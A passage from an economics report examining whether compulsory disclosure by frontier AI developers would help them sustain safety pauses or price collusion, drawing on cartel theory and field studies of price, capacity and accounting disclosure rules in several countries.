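On that reasoning, a rule requiring developers to publish the compute they used last quarter would help them check whether rivals are keeping to an understanding, but would not help them reach one. If developers also announce their training plans or call publicly for a common pace, those statements may give them a way to reach one.

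Overgaard and Møllgaard also explain why firms might welcome compulsory publication. In a voluntary exchange, each member is tempted to misreport its prices and sales. A government agency that collects the figures and prosecutes false reports removes that problem at public expense.

### The same inequality for a safety pause

The same inequality applies when firms coordinate on something other than a high price. Suppose several developers agree to pause training above some level of capability while safety research catches up. Let *T* be what a developer gains each month by secretly continuing to train, and *D* what it loses each month after the others find out and resume training. As before, the pause can last if δ^*L* is at least *T*/(*T* + *D*). Faster and more detailed data on training would therefore make it easier to sustain either a safety pause or a slowdown whose only purpose is profit.

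Beneficial and harmful slowdowns differ in who gains. When the two firms in the example hold back, their joint profit rises by $4 a month and buyers lose $14, for a net loss of $10. If holding back also spared outsiders expected harm worth more than $10 a month, society would gain overall, although buyers would still pay more. Some models of an AI race include such accident risks explicitly. The firms face the same *T* and *D* in both cases, so a regulator can't support only the beneficial kind of slowdown by adjusting how quickly the data arrives or how detailed it is.

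It may work better to select data by subject. Developers who have paused training need to see one another's training runs, while developers who want to keep prices up need to see prices or the capacity on sale. A rule could cover training runs and leave out prices and capacity. This wouldn't separate the two motives completely, since postponing a new model may also protect the price of the old one.

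A pause is also more fragile than a price agreement in one respect. A firm that cheats on price usually loses its advantage when rivals respond, but a developer that trains in secret for several months may keep its lead. Suppose the lead leaves it earning $17 a month after the race resumes, rather than $16. Then *D* falls to $1, and the longest tolerable delay falls from six months to three. If the lead leaves it earning $18 a month or more, even immediate data would not deter cheating. Early warning is therefore more valuable for a pause, since the lead presumably grows the longer the training goes unnoticed. Annual reports would probably do little to police a pause, since a whole training run can fit between two of them.

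Sincere fear of an accident, by contrast, lowers *T*, because a developer that expects to be harmed itself gains less by carrying on alone. Developers who were frightened enough would hold back even if data on their rivals came slowly or not at all, so they would need a disclosure rule least.

### Cartels that hide information from their own members

Several cartels have deliberately avoided sharing detailed data, which is puzzling if fast, detailed data helps firms police one another. Members of a European cartel in isostatic graphite passed a calculator around the table and each secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw the total but not any other firm's figure. Cartels in plasterboard, copper plumbing tubes and low-density polyethylene sent their figures to an intermediary that returned only totals. These groups were already breaking the law, so they are unlikely to have done this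 to comply with it.

*Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) suggests that cartel members withheld information from one another because it would have helped them cheat. More information makes cheating easier to detect and helps a cartel adjust its prices to conditions, but it also helps a cheating firm choose which market to target and what to charge. The help to cheating firms dominates when a cartel divides the market so that each firm sells only in its home territory. A firm notices without any shared data when it loses a home customer to a rival, and it can set its home price from what it knows about home demand, so data about other territories is mainly useful for breaking the agreement and selling there.

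In one example, each firm serves its home market at no cost and any other at a cost of 1 per unit. With the plotted values and a 90% chance that demand stays the same from one period to the next, the home firm charges 1.55 if recent demand was weak and 1.95 if it was strong. An intruder that knows which price it faces can charge just below it, and earns 1.35 per market on average. One that sees only industry totals does best by always charging just under 1.55, and earns 1.07. Firm-level data makes an invasion about 26% more profitable in most markets, so firms have to be more patient to resist invading.

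Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner (2026), in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, studied a real bidding ring that, when it feared defection, similarly kept the chosen winner's bid secret from the members who had agreed to lose. A member who wanted to undercut that bid had to guess how low to go, and risked cheating without winning the contract. Kawai and colleagues applied their model to the ring's bids and estimated that the firms' profits could rise by about 56% if the winner varied its bid unpredictably.

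The counter-argument is narrow. Sugaya and Wolitzky also report that, when demand is linear, full transparency is best for colluding firms that repeatedly choose quantities, as in the worked example above, or set prices for differentiated products. Secrecy would help AI developers collude only if they had divided up their customers, perhaps by country or type of work, and each could tell on its own when a rival entered its market. A safety pause involves no such division. A developer can't tell from its own sales whether a rival is training in secret, so it needs shared data much more.

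### Intermediaries that choose what firms see

The cartels' calculator showed only the total. An intermediary that sees all the data can be more selective about what it reveals, and recent theoretical work examines what it would disclose if it worked for the firms.

*Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) assumes that firms sell identical products, so the cheapest seller takes the whole market, and that only an intermediary knows how strong demand is. The firms try to keep prices up by threatening to compete fiercely if anyone undercuts. As Rotemberg and Saloner argued in 1986, undercutting is most tempting when demand is strong, because the whole market is worth most then. Firms that know demand is strong may therefore have to charge less to prevent undercutting.

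The table shows a case with two firms and no costs. Sales are either 6 minus the price or 10 minus the price, with equal probability, and δ is 0.55 per period. Each row assumes that the firms reach the most profitable outcome they can sustain.

| What the intermediary reveals | Price when demand is weak | Price when demand is strong | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | $3.00 | $1.70 | $11.60 | $19.50 |
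| Nothing | $4.00 | $4.00 | $16.00 | $10.00 |
| About two-thirds of weak periods | $3.00 if revealed, $4.49 if not | $4.49 | $16.50 | $9.30 |

Full disclosure is by far the best for buyers here, because it provokes price cuts when demand is strong. The firms do best when the intermediary reveals many of the periods of weak demand and mixes the rest with the strong ones. They can then charge less in the periods they know are weak, but they never know for certain that demand is strong, so they are less tempted to undercut each other.

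Full disclosure harms buyers when the firms are more patient. Once δ reaches about 0.6, the firms can charge the monopoly price at every level of demand. The firms then get $17 and buyers get $8.50 under full disclosure, compared with $16 and $10 if the intermediary reveals nothing. So even in this simple market, a rule requiring disclosure of all information about demand could help or harm buyers, depending on how much the firms care about the future.

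Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, when demand can take many values, the intermediary's best policy is to reveal demand when it is below a cutoff and hide it when it is above. At every level of demand, prices are then at least as high as under full disclosure. But for differentiated products with linear demand, the firms prefer full disclosure. And when the unknown is a shared production cost rather than demand, giving the intermediary better information can benefit buyers.

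RealPage is an obvious real-world counterpart to the model. Its software recommends rents to competing landlords but withholds the detailed data behind them. However, the documented reason for withholding the data is antitrust risk, and Sugaya and Wolitzky found no direct evidence that RealPage withholds it to stop landlords from undercutting each other.

These predictions assume that firms reason their way to the best available arrangement. *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (Wang and Ye, 2026) instead simulates two simple learning programs that set prices by trial and error, using the same two levels of demand as in the table. Each program chose among 11 prices and remembered only the previous period. As predicted, the selective policy could produce higher profits than full disclosure. But the results for full disclosure and no disclosure were the reverse of those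 predicted. Patient programs earned more with no disclosure, and impatient ones earned more with full disclosure.

Part of the explanation may be that the extra information made the task harder. A program given only last period's two prices had to learn about 121 situations, while one also given demand in both periods had to learn about 484. That might explain why patient programs did worse with disclosure, but not why impatient ones did better. Today's AI agents are far more capable than these programs, so the reversal may not apply to them. Still, it makes the theory a less reliable guide to markets where software sets prices.

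An intermediary also needs firms to report truthfully. *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (Bonatti, Dahleh and Horel, 2026) analyses a platform that collects each firm's private data and sells back recommendations. A firm might lie about its own situation to influence what the platform tells its rivals. Unless the platform can vary its fees with what firms report, it can't use their private data and can pass on only what it knows about the market as a whole. A legal duty to report accurately could replace those fees, so a disclosure rule might again give firms something they could not easily arrange for themselves.

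Anyone who collects AI developers' data and decides how much to release would be in a similar position to these intermediaries. In theory, what they should release depends heavily on whom they serve. In the price-setting market that Bonatti and colleagues examine, a platform serving buyers would tell firms nothing about demand or about one another. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model with linear demand, such a platform would tell firms only whether demand was above or below a threshold, chosen so that news of strong demand sets off a price war.

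## Field studies of rules that made prices public

Several governments have made firms publish prices, usually hoping that buyers would shop around and force prices down. In five markets that economists have studied, prices or profit margins rose in three and fell in two. The firms had far more at stake than students in laboratory experiments. But other conditions were changing at the same time, so each estimate depends on how well the study's comparison separates the rule's effect from those changes.

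### Secret discounts on Danish concrete

Ready-mixed concrete normally keeps for only about two hours in a mixer lorry, so a plant competes with the few others within about 20 miles. In the early 1990s, Danish producers had public list prices that rarely changed, and gave individual customers large secret discounts. In October 1993, the competition authority decided to publish what customers paid. It collected invoices from 18 plants in three regions. For two grades of concrete, it published each plant's list price, its average price and the average of its five lowest prices.

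*Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?* (Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard, 1997) found that average prices for these grades rose 19% between January and October 1994. Consumer prices rose about 2% over the same period, and cement became cheaper.

The change was sharpest around Aarhus. The authority released its first figures on 8 April 1994, and between April and July prices at four plants in the area rose by 20–25%. The plants' prices initially differed from their average by up to 30%, but by late 1995 they were within 2–4% of it and the largest discounts had disappeared. Prices rose less in Copenhagen, where the authority had sampled only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the sampled plants had no close neighbours to coordinate with.

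A shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation. Danish construction was recovering from a recession, but producers made less concrete in 1994 than in 1991. In 1987, they used only about 41% of their capacity to make over 50% more concrete than in 1994.

The study's weak point is its lack of a comparison. Albaek and colleagues had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the authority published nothing. The authority held some earlier data but would not share it. January 1994 might therefore have been an unusually low starting point, such as the end of a price war. The four Aarhus plants carry about 60% of the weight in the national figure, so it mostly describes one city. Because the authority sampled only the first month of each quarter, producers could have moved their discounts to other months, in which case the figures overstate the rise.

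The authority nevertheless concluded that actual prices had moved closer to list prices only by rising, and so it stopped publishing prices in 1996.

### Petrol stations in Chile

Chile's government introduced its rule in stages, which gives a better comparison. From March 2012, petrol stations in the Santiago region had to post their prices on a government website and update them within 15 minutes of a change at the pump. The rest of the country joined by July. *Who Benefits from Information Disclosure?* (Luco, 2018) compared stations already on the website with those not yet on it, across six cities. Disclosure raised margins (the retail price minus taxes and the wholesale price) by about 6.5 pesos a litre, or 9%. Margins rose by a similar amount at all four major brands, and most of the effect had appeared within a month of the last regions joining.

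The change in margins varied widely, from a rise of about 12% in the poorest areas to a fall of about 4% in the richest. Luco used data from a smartphone app to measure how often people near each station looked up prices. Margins fell where people searched a lot, and once Luco controlled for searching, income no longer had a clear effect.

Luco's figures also show how far drivers had to search to save more than the 6.5-peso rise. Compared with choosing a station at random, buying from the cheapest one within 5 km saved an average of 8.5 pesos a litre, while buying from the cheapest within 3 km saved 5.4 pesos.

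The main statistical weakness is that the stations joined in only four groups, so chance differences between a few regions could affect the result considerably. Luco used a method designed for small numbers of groups and still found the result after dropping any one city. The evidence on searching is weaker than the evidence on the average rise, because the app could not distinguish drivers from station managers checking on rivals, and places where people search more may differ in other ways.

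### Israeli supermarkets

From May 2015, Israeli supermarket chains had to put the price of every item in every store online and keep it up to date. Ater and Rigbi (2019), in *Price Transparency, Media and Informative Advertising*, hired a survey firm to record shelf prices during the year before. They compared later changes in supermarket prices with changes in four groups of prices that the rule should not have affected: the same items in the chains' online shops, where prices were already visible; items whose prices a consumer organisation already published; and similar items in drugstores and in small grocery shops, both of which were exempt. Supermarket prices fell by 4–5% relative to these groups, with the largest falls at expensive chains and in stores with little local competition.

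Few shoppers used the new price-comparison websites, but journalists used the data to run surveys covering hundreds of items, and discount chains quoted these surveys in their advertisements. A chain's claim to be cheap is more believable when a newspaper's comparison supports it. The chains also began charging the same price in all their stores, perhaps because customers could now see when their own branch charged more.

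None of the four comparison groups is perfect. A chain that cut its shelf prices may have cut its online prices too, which would hide part of the effect. The survey also began after parliament had passed the law, so some chains may already have been adjusting. But the groups have different flaws, so they are unlikely to all give the same wrong answer.

### German fuel

Since September 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to a unit of the federal competition authority, which passes the data to apps and websites. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2023), in *Whom to Inform about Prices?*, compared German stations with French ones before and after the change. Petrol prices fell by about 2.7% and diesel prices by about 1.8%. Most of the pump price is tax and crude oil, so these effects were large for the stations. The margin on petrol fell by about 3 cents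 a litre, compared with a typical margin of about 11 cents. The effect peaked in January 2014, when public interest in the apps was high, and later settled at 1–2%.

Petrol prices fell further than diesel prices after the rule, even though the same filling stations sell both fuels. Diesel drivers cover about twice the distance that petrol drivers do each year, so they have more reason to track prices. Before the rule, they reported prices to a major smartphone app more often per car than petrol drivers did. Petrol drivers therefore had more to learn from the rule. Prices fell again where local radio stations began reading out the cheapest offers.

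Sellers had much less to learn from the rule. Before it took effect, the authority had found that the large oil companies made their stations check local rivals' prices several times a day. Montag argues that this limited the risk that the rule would help them collude.

The German result depends partly on what German prices are compared with. In *The impact of the market transparency unit for fuels on gasoline prices*, Dewenter, Heimeshoff and Lüth (2017) used a panel of 27 European countries and found that both fuels became more expensive. Horvath (2019) found that station margins fell by 1–2 cents a litre. In *New Evidence on Price Effects of Transparency Regulations in European Fuel Markets*, Bernhardt, Breiderhoff and Dewenter (2025) found that prices fell by 2–3 cents. Montag and colleagues also found a fall when they used the other EU countries as the comparison instead of France. A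 fall now looks much more likely than a rise, though its size remains uncertain. The prices from before the rule are another weakness, since app users had reported them voluntarily. If they mostly reported bargains, the true fall was larger.

### Alberta's unnamed offers

In a wholesale electricity market, each generator states how much power it would supply and at what price, and the operator accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough. These offers reveal more than market prices do. *Your bids are showing* (Ravi, 2026) reports that from 2000 to 2017, Alberta's operator published the prices in these offers shortly after each hour, without the firms' names.

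A simplified example shows why rivals would care. Suppose three generators each have 400 megawatts (MW) of capacity that costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run. Demand is 900 MW, and every generator is paid the highest accepted price. If all three ask for $30, none makes a profit. If one asks for $200, the other two sell all their output, but the operator still needs 100 MW from the high bidder, so the price is $200. In that hour, the high bidder makes a profit of $17,000 and each of the others makes $68,000.

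This high-priced offer is a way of withholding output, which each firm would prefer a rival to do. The market price shows that some firm asked for $200, but not which firm or what the others asked for. A firm that can see the offers soon afterwards can tell which rivals are leaving the withholding to others, and punish them. Because the auction repeats every hour, rivals notice a change much sooner than the concrete producers, who waited three months for their data.

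Leaving out the names did not prevent this. Ravi writes that economists who studied the market found firms responding to changes in particular rivals' offers as the report revealed them, which suggests that the firms knew whose offers they were reading. Some firms also used distinctive patterns in their offers, which appear to have helped them coordinate on high prices. For instance, a firm that always priced its most expensive blocks a few odd cents apart would be easy to recognise. Public data can also reveal a plant's identity. Of the disguised Texas generating units that could be checked, Ravi matched a quarter to the right plant.

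Analysts at Alberta's market surveillance administrator estimated that publication raised the average price by about 4%, costing buyers roughly $1.1 billion between 2010 and 2015. The regulator ordered the operator to stop publishing the report. The evidence on cost is less direct than the evidence that firms recognised one another's offers, because the operator published the report throughout those six years and the analysts had to infer what prices would have been without it. Firms that meet in an auction every hour and know a good deal about one another's costs might have kept prices fairly high even without the report.

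The same kind of data can also expose market power. Xu, Sánchez Canales and colleagues (2025), in *Market power abuse in wholesale electricity markets*, studied hourly output from 40 German generating units between 2019 and 2024. For each extra euro a company could gain by withholding a megawatt, a unit was about 1% more likely to stand idle when it could have run profitably. Outsiders could not have found this pattern in market totals, but they didn't need the unit-level data within the hour, and a watchdog could obtain it without showing it to competitors.

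### Why prices rose in some markets and fell in others

The table compares what the five rules revealed and what sellers could see beforehand.

| Market | Age of the published data | Sellers named | What rivals could see before | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish concrete | About three months | Yes | List prices, but not discounts | Prices up 15–20% |
| Chilean petrol | Minutes | Yes | Pump prices, by visiting | Margins up 9% |
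| Alberta electricity | Shortly after the hour | No, but recognisable | No individual offers | Prices up about 4% |
| Israeli groceries | Continuously updated | Yes | Shelf prices, by visiting | Prices down 4–5% |
| German fuel | Real time | Yes | Pump prices, which they checked daily | Petrol down 2.7%, diesel down 1.8% |

One explanation is that prices fall when buyers use the data. This fits the areas of Chile where drivers searched most, and the gap between petrol and diesel in Germany. It fits Israel only if buyers can also use the data indirectly, because few shoppers there looked up prices themselves. The information reached them through journalists and advertisements, and a cheap chain gained customers because shoppers learned that it was cheap. Martin (2020), in *Market Transparency and Consumer Search*, estimated that German drivers would do best if apps showed only the cheapest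 20% of prices, since stations would then compete to be listed.

Austria is harder to explain. Bernhardt and colleagues found that a 2011 law there at first lowered petrol prices, but that later transparency measures reversed the drop and ended in a price increase. Easier searching doesn't guarantee lower prices either. In April 2026, Germany introduced a rule that lets stations raise fuel prices only at noon. *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (Jung, Schildknecht and colleagues, 2026) found that the rule made searching simpler but raised average margins. DICE (2026), one of the institutes behind the study, put the rise for petrol at about six cents a litre. That estimate covers only two weeks on either side of the change, during a war that was disrupting oil prices. The rise may also be due more to the limit on when stations can raise prices than to what drivers can see.

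The number of sellers might also explain why the results differ. *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?* (Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter, 2026) found that the German rule worked better where there were more sellers. In Denmark, prices rose most in a city with only a handful of plants. But the number of nearby rivals made no clear difference in Chile. In Israel, where a few chains dominate the grocery trade, prices fell most where local competition was weakest, perhaps because they had further to fall. A small number of sellers makes coordination possible, but it isn't enough to predict that disclosure will lead to it.

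Whether a rule identified individual sellers doesn't explain why prices fell in some cases and not in others, either. All four rules about retail or invoice prices named the sellers, and prices fell under two of them. Hiding names in Alberta achieved little because firms recognised one another anyway. None of the five rules published only totals that concealed each firm's figures, so the studies don't show what effect that would have.

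In one case, competition softened after a firm lost information. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, studied petrol companies that shared detailed price data until an antitrust settlement cut one of them off, after which margins rose. A company that can't see its rivals' price cuts can't quickly match them, so rivals have less reason to fear a price war. This finding matters more for private exchanges than for public rules, which let everyone read the same data.

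The new information that buyers and sellers each gained explains more of the pattern. German sellers already knew one another's prices and many drivers did not, so the rule mostly informed drivers. In Denmark, discounts had been secret from both buyers and rival sellers, but the rivals could do more with the data. A builder can learn little from a three-month-old average about the price a plant would quote today, while a competitor can see quite clearly who has been discounting. Old data can therefore lose most of its value to buyers and still be useful for policing rivals.

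Israel still doesn't fit neatly, because competing chains also became able to see thousands of prices continuously. With only five cases that differ in so many ways, any explanation will match some of the results by luck.

### What AI rivals do not already know

AI developers already publish list prices for access to their models, and competitors can read them, so a rule requiring publication would change very little. Danish concrete producers also had public list prices, and prices rose after the authority revealed their discounts. The closest equivalent to those discounts in AI would be the terms that developers negotiate with large corporate customers. Albaek and colleagues point to a similar case in the United States, where Congress made railways disclose their contract terms. The economists who studied it concluded that freight rates rose because the railways could coordinate more easily.

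Disclosure rules for AI are more concerned with training, safety and capabilities than with prices, and they may help buyers less, relative to rivals, than the petrol rules did. Knowing how much computing power went into two models does little to help a business choose between them, but a competing developer can learn a good deal from it. Buyers would then mostly not respond in the way that lowered prices in Germany. Capability evaluations are more like Israel's grocery prices, since journalists and independent testers can turn them into comparisons that customers understand. But outsiders can already test a model once it is on sale, so the new information would mostly concern models that customers can't yet buy.

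Alberta's experience suggests that removing developers' names would do little to hide their identities. There are fewer frontier developers than there are power plants in most electricity markets, and a very large training run would be hard to mistake for someone else's. Rivals could probably also identify the developer from public information about data centres and release dates.

None of these studies can show whether developers would use such information to slow down, speed up or do neither. They measured the prices of familiar products in established industries, where sellers had no technological lead to protect. A petrol station can change its price in minutes, but a developer that learns about a rival's training run may need months to change its own. Firms that disclose capacity or investment plans are a closer comparison.

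The slower pace also makes early judgments of an AI disclosure rule unreliable. Luco cites research on Perth, Australia, where petrol stations had to tell the authorities each day their prices for the next day. The stations took twelve years to learn to use the system to coordinate prices effectively. A regulator that saw no change in the first year or two would have little reason to conclude that the AI rule was harmless.

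## Field studies of published capacity plans and company accounts

Capacity plans and company accounts resemble data on training runs more closely than prices do. Rivals can learn from a firm's capacity plans what it will be able to do later, and from its accounts whether it can afford to. Data on training runs show how much computing power an AI developer has and how much it is willing to spend. Studies of capacity plans and accounts have produced conflicting findings on whether such information helps rivals hold back together.

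### Airlines that praised "capacity discipline"

Listed US companies report their results every quarter, and executives usually discuss them on a public call with financial analysts. Airline executives often used these calls, which other airlines could listen to, to praise "capacity discipline", meaning limits on the number of seats they offered. In April 2010, according to ProMarket, United's chief executive said that "the only way the industry can fully recover" was through capacity discipline.

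Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, examined whether such talk helped airlines cut seats together. They collected 520 call transcripts from 11 airlines, covering late 2002 to 2016, and marked each call on which executives used the phrase. To catch other wordings, they used software to flag 248 transcripts that mentioned capacity along with demand or GDP, then read them all and counted the 105 that all three researchers judged relevant. The seven "legacy" airlines, older carriers such as American, Delta and United, raised the subject on 41% of their calls. Low-cost airlines seldom did, so the study followed only what the legacy airlines said.

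Aryal and colleagues then counted the seats on each airport-to-airport route over the three months after a call. When at least two legacy airlines flew a route and all of them had talked about capacity discipline, airlines on that route offered about 2% fewer seats. Fares were about 0.6% higher, which is less than $2 on a $300 ticket and could be due to chance.

The study compared each airline's routes with its other routes in the same quarter. It would not have found the 2% gap if the airlines had simply expected weak demand, told investors their plans and trimmed all their routes equally. The cut also depended on which airlines had talked to investors about their plans.

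| Who had talked about capacity discipline | Change in an airline's seats (standard error) |
|---|---|
| Every legacy airline on the route | −2.02% (0.60) |
| All but one of them | −0.22% (0.45) |
| All its legacy rivals, but not the airline itself | −0.10% (0.74) |
| The airline itself, but none of its legacy rivals | +1.72% (0.66) |
| The airline itself, on a route it had to itself | +2.60% (0.74) |

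The two increases are probably partly illusory, because when an airline cuts seats on some routes, its other routes look larger by comparison. When Aryal and colleagues looked only at routes served by a single airline, the increase shrank to 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The third row reports a test of another innocent explanation, that airlines learned about demand from one another's calls. If that were so, an airline that had kept quiet should also have cut its seats after hearing all its rivals predict a weak market, but it did not.

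This does not prove coordination. The executives chose when to talk, and Aryal and colleagues advise caution for that reason. Demand may have been weakest on the routes where the airlines that spoke competed with each other. Seats were also about 0.7% above their usual level just before a period of joint talk. Aryal and colleagues took this as reassuring, but it may mean that airlines praised discipline after adding too many seats and would have cut some of them anyway. When the study treated all of a city's airports as one market, the effect disappeared unless New York and Washington, which have three airports each, were left out. Even so, without some coordination it is hard to explain why seats fell only where every legacy airline had spoken.

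### Contracts that firms stopped hiding

Firms may coordinate in public because doing so in secret has become too risky. *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism* (Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, 2016) tested this idea using leniency laws, which let a cartel member escape punishment by confessing and providing evidence. Many countries adopted such laws after the United States strengthened its own in 1993. When a country that supplied much of a US industry's imports passed one, international cartels in that industry became more likely to collapse. Individual US firms had little influence over when other countries passed these laws, so the timing is close to a natural experiment.

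Listed US companies must file their most important sales contracts with the securities regulator, but they can ask to black out details such as prices. Bourveau and colleagues found that firms made fewer of these requests when their industry became more exposed to leniency laws. After Canada's law, for example, three US drug companies stopped blacking out their contracts. Executives in exposed industries also used words such as "product" and "customer" more often in their opening remarks on earnings calls.

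The evidence on calls covers 1,605 firms, but increased competition could explain it. Leniency laws made markets more competitive, and executives in a more competitive market might naturally talk more about their customers. Competition is a less likely explanation for the evidence on contracts, because it would normally give a firm more reason to hide its prices. But that evidence comes from only 414 cases, each covering one firm in one year.

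The study's design provides good evidence that tougher cartel enforcement changed what firms disclosed, but much weaker evidence on whether the disclosures then softened competition. Profitability fell substantially at exposed firms that did not talk more about their products, and only slightly at those that did. However, firms chose how much to say, and those with good products may have had both more to talk about and higher profits. Prices and margins also fell overall after the laws, so public disclosure replaced secret agreements only in part, if at all.

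In *Facilitating Tacit Collusion through Voluntary Disclosure*, Pawliczek, Skinner and Zechman (2019) found a similar pattern without a natural experiment. Firms disclosed more when their investors also owned shares in competitors, which gives firms less reason to compete.

In the study by Bourveau and colleagues, the change in disclosure was larger among large firms and in industries that were concentrated or had many patents. It was smaller in industries that were growing fast or whose products differed more. Frontier AI has few leading firms but is growing quickly, so it is unclear from these results whether the change would be larger or smaller there.

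### Cartels whose members published better accounts

More detailed company accounts seem to have made secret cartels end sooner. Goncharov and Peter (2018), in *Does reporting transparency affect industry coordination?*, studied cartels that the European Commission convicted between 1980 and 2010. Some members followed their own country's accounting rules, while others followed US or international standards, which usually require more detail, including sales for each line of business. Cartels lasted an average of 9.48 years for the firms with the more detailed accounts and 11.37 years for the others.

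This is surprising if reliable data deters cheating, as the theory of tacit coordination suggests. Some cartels did use accounts this way. For example, members of a carbonless paper cartel checked the sales figures they gave one another against their published accounts. But cartel members often cheat anyway, and the others may start a price war when they find out, or have to pay for costly policing.

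Goncharov and Peter's other results fit this explanation. Detailed accounts shortened cartels mainly where cheating was more likely, such as in cartels without a trade association to police the agreement. They had no clear effect on the 22% of cartels that used one. Cartels also ended sooner when their members reported sales for more lines of business, which makes extra sales harder to hide in a company-wide total.

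The study's main weakness is that its data include only convicted cartels. If good accounts helped some cartels run smoothly and escape detection, the study would miss them. Goncharov and Peter found the same result among cartels that had broken up before investigators arrived, but that sample also leaves out cartels that nobody discovered. Many firms also adopted international standards by choice, perhaps while expanding abroad, and expansion can itself unsettle a cartel. Goncharov and Peter tried to allow for this, but still call their results "suggestive, not conclusive".

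The two studies of accounts may conflict less than they appear to. The cartels that Goncharov and Peter studied already met in secret and exchanged sales figures, so published accounts mainly helped them catch members who lied. The firms that Bourveau and colleagues studied were losing their ways to communicate secretly, and public information may have been the best substitute. These firms could also choose what to reveal, like the students who mostly shared facts that softened competition. Accounting standards, by contrast, made cartel members publish figures that some would rather have hidden. A disclosure rule for AI would also be compulsory, but it could break up a cartel only if developers were already colluding in secret.

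### What weak accounts tell a strong rival

Accounts also show how long a firm could survive predation, in which a competitor cuts prices or spends heavily to drive it out of the market. Bernard (2016), in *Is the risk of product market predation a cost of disclosure?*, gives the example of Quidsi, the company behind Diapers.com. In 2010, Amazon cut its nappy prices by a third, and Quidsi's founder estimated that Amazon was on course to lose $100 million on nappies in three months. Quidsi could not raise enough money to keep competing and sold itself to Amazon.

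Suppose a price war would cost a large firm $5 million a month, and the firm would gain $40 million if its rival left the market. If the firm knows the rival's cash will last only six months, the war costs $30 million and is worth starting. But if the cash is equally likely to last six months or 16, the firm would be paying $30 million for an even chance of gaining $40 million, so it would do better to leave the rival alone.

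A weak firm can therefore protect itself by hiding its accounts, but only if some strong firms hide theirs too. Otherwise, hiding them would reveal that the firm is weak. Strong firms have a reason to hide their accounts, since high profits attract imitators. If a rule makes every firm publish, weak firms lose this protection.

Germany has required limited companies to publish accounts since 1987, but for years it hardly enforced the rule, and only about 10% complied. When it introduced serious penalties in 2006, compliance rose to about 90%. Bernard used the newly published accounts to see what sort of firms had not been complying. Of the 31,305 private companies in the sample, which excluded the smallest, 55% had not published before the change.

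Firms with more debt and less cash than others in their industry were more likely to hide their accounts. A firm two standard deviations above the average on this measure was about 8 percentage points more likely to do so than an average firm. The link was stronger for firms that were smaller or less profitable than their rivals, and in industries with at least one listed company, which can usually raise money more easily. It was weaker in industries where firms tend to sell under advance contracts, which a price war can't quickly take away.

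Weak firms might instead have been hiding their figures from customers and suppliers. Bernard replies that important business partners can ask to see the figures privately, and that this explanation doesn't account for the role of listed rivals. Some firms may not have been thinking strategically. *Financial Transparency of Private Firms* (Gassen and Muhn, 2024) reports a randomised experiment with more than 25,000 German firms that could restrict access to their accounts. Many did not know they could, as Gassen and Muhn explain in *Is Financial Disclosure Worth It for Private Firms?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

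Bernard also followed the firms for two or three years after they had to publish. Those that had previously hidden their accounts lost market share compared with those that had not, and were less likely to survive. The financially weak firms among them lost even more market share, though Bernard found no further drop in their survival. The study provides good evidence that weak firms feared predation, but its evidence that they suffered it is much weaker, because these years included the 2008 financial crisis and the firms that had chosen to hide their accounts may have differed from the others in ways the accounts don't show.

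### Whether compulsory accounts keep out new firms

Established firms' compulsory accounts could also give newcomers some guidance on how much debt they can safely take on. Newcomers know less than established firms about how much demand and costs vary, which makes this harder to judge. Bernard, Kaya and Wertz, in *Entry and Capital Structure Mimicking in Concentrated Markets*, point out that a poor choice is hard to reverse.

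Breuer's *How Does Financial-Reporting Regulation Affect Industry-wide Resource Allocation?* measured the overall effect of reporting rules on competition. These rules often apply only to firms above a certain size, so they cover most firms in an industry of large companies and few in an industry of small ones. Breuer used these differences in coverage to compare industries. Compulsory publication appeared to increase competition, while compulsory audits appeared only to add a fixed cost that discouraged smaller entrants.

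Breuer later found coding errors that had affected the measures of both reporting and auditing. *Correction to "How Does Financial‐Reporting Regulation Affect Industry‐Wide Resource Allocation?"* (Breuer, 2025) reports weaker evidence that publication increases competition and mixed evidence on whether it brings in new firms. The correction matters because Breuer's design comes closest to answering a lawmaker's question. A legal threshold, rather than the firms themselves, determined how many had to publish, and the study measured competition directly. The other studies either measured something else or relied on differences that firms had chosen.

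### The closest matches in AI

The airline study is the best guide to what might happen if developers published their plans for computing power. An airline can move an aircraft to another route within weeks. A developer can also quickly switch the chips it already has between training new models and serving customers, but it may wait much longer for new chips. Announcements about the pace of training therefore resemble the airlines' promises more closely than announcements about new data centres do.

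The airlines offered fewer seats only where every legacy airline had talked about capacity, and their quarterly calls gave them a regular occasion to talk. A rule requiring all developers to publish their training plans on the same date would create a similar occasion, which they could use to slow down together for safety or for profit.

Figures on past training would be more useful for policing an agreement than for reaching one. A report that divides a developer's computing power among training, safety research and serving customers resembles the detailed accounts in Goncharov and Peter's study. A single total could hide a training run, just as a company-wide sales figure could hide a cartel member's extra sales. If developers had agreed to pause training, the detailed report might end the pause sooner by exposing a developer that was cheating. Ending an agreement early would be bad for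 a price cartel but not necessarily for safety, because a pause that one developer is secretly breaking protects outsiders much less than they think.

There is less evidence about unreleased models. The contracts and discussions of products that Bourveau and colleagues studied are the nearest equivalent, but they mostly concerned ordinary sales, whereas rivals may learn from news of an unreleased model that they have fallen behind. None of these studies measured whether rivals responded by speeding up their own research. The nearest evidence is a study by Badertscher and colleagues, cited by Bernard, which found that firms' investment responds more strongly to new opportunities when listed companies in their industry publish information. Speeding up research to catch up with a competitor would be one form of that response.

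Disclosures of spending commitments and cash reserves are the most similar to the German accounts. If a developer has promised to buy large amounts of computing power and needs new investment to pay for it, a richer rival that knew this could estimate how long to keep prices low to put the developer in trouble. Long contracts with customers would offer some protection, as they seem to have done in Germany. Listed developers already have to publish much of this information for investors, but a safety rule that made private developers publish it too could expose the weaker ones to predation.

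## What frontier AI disclosure rules reveal, and to whom

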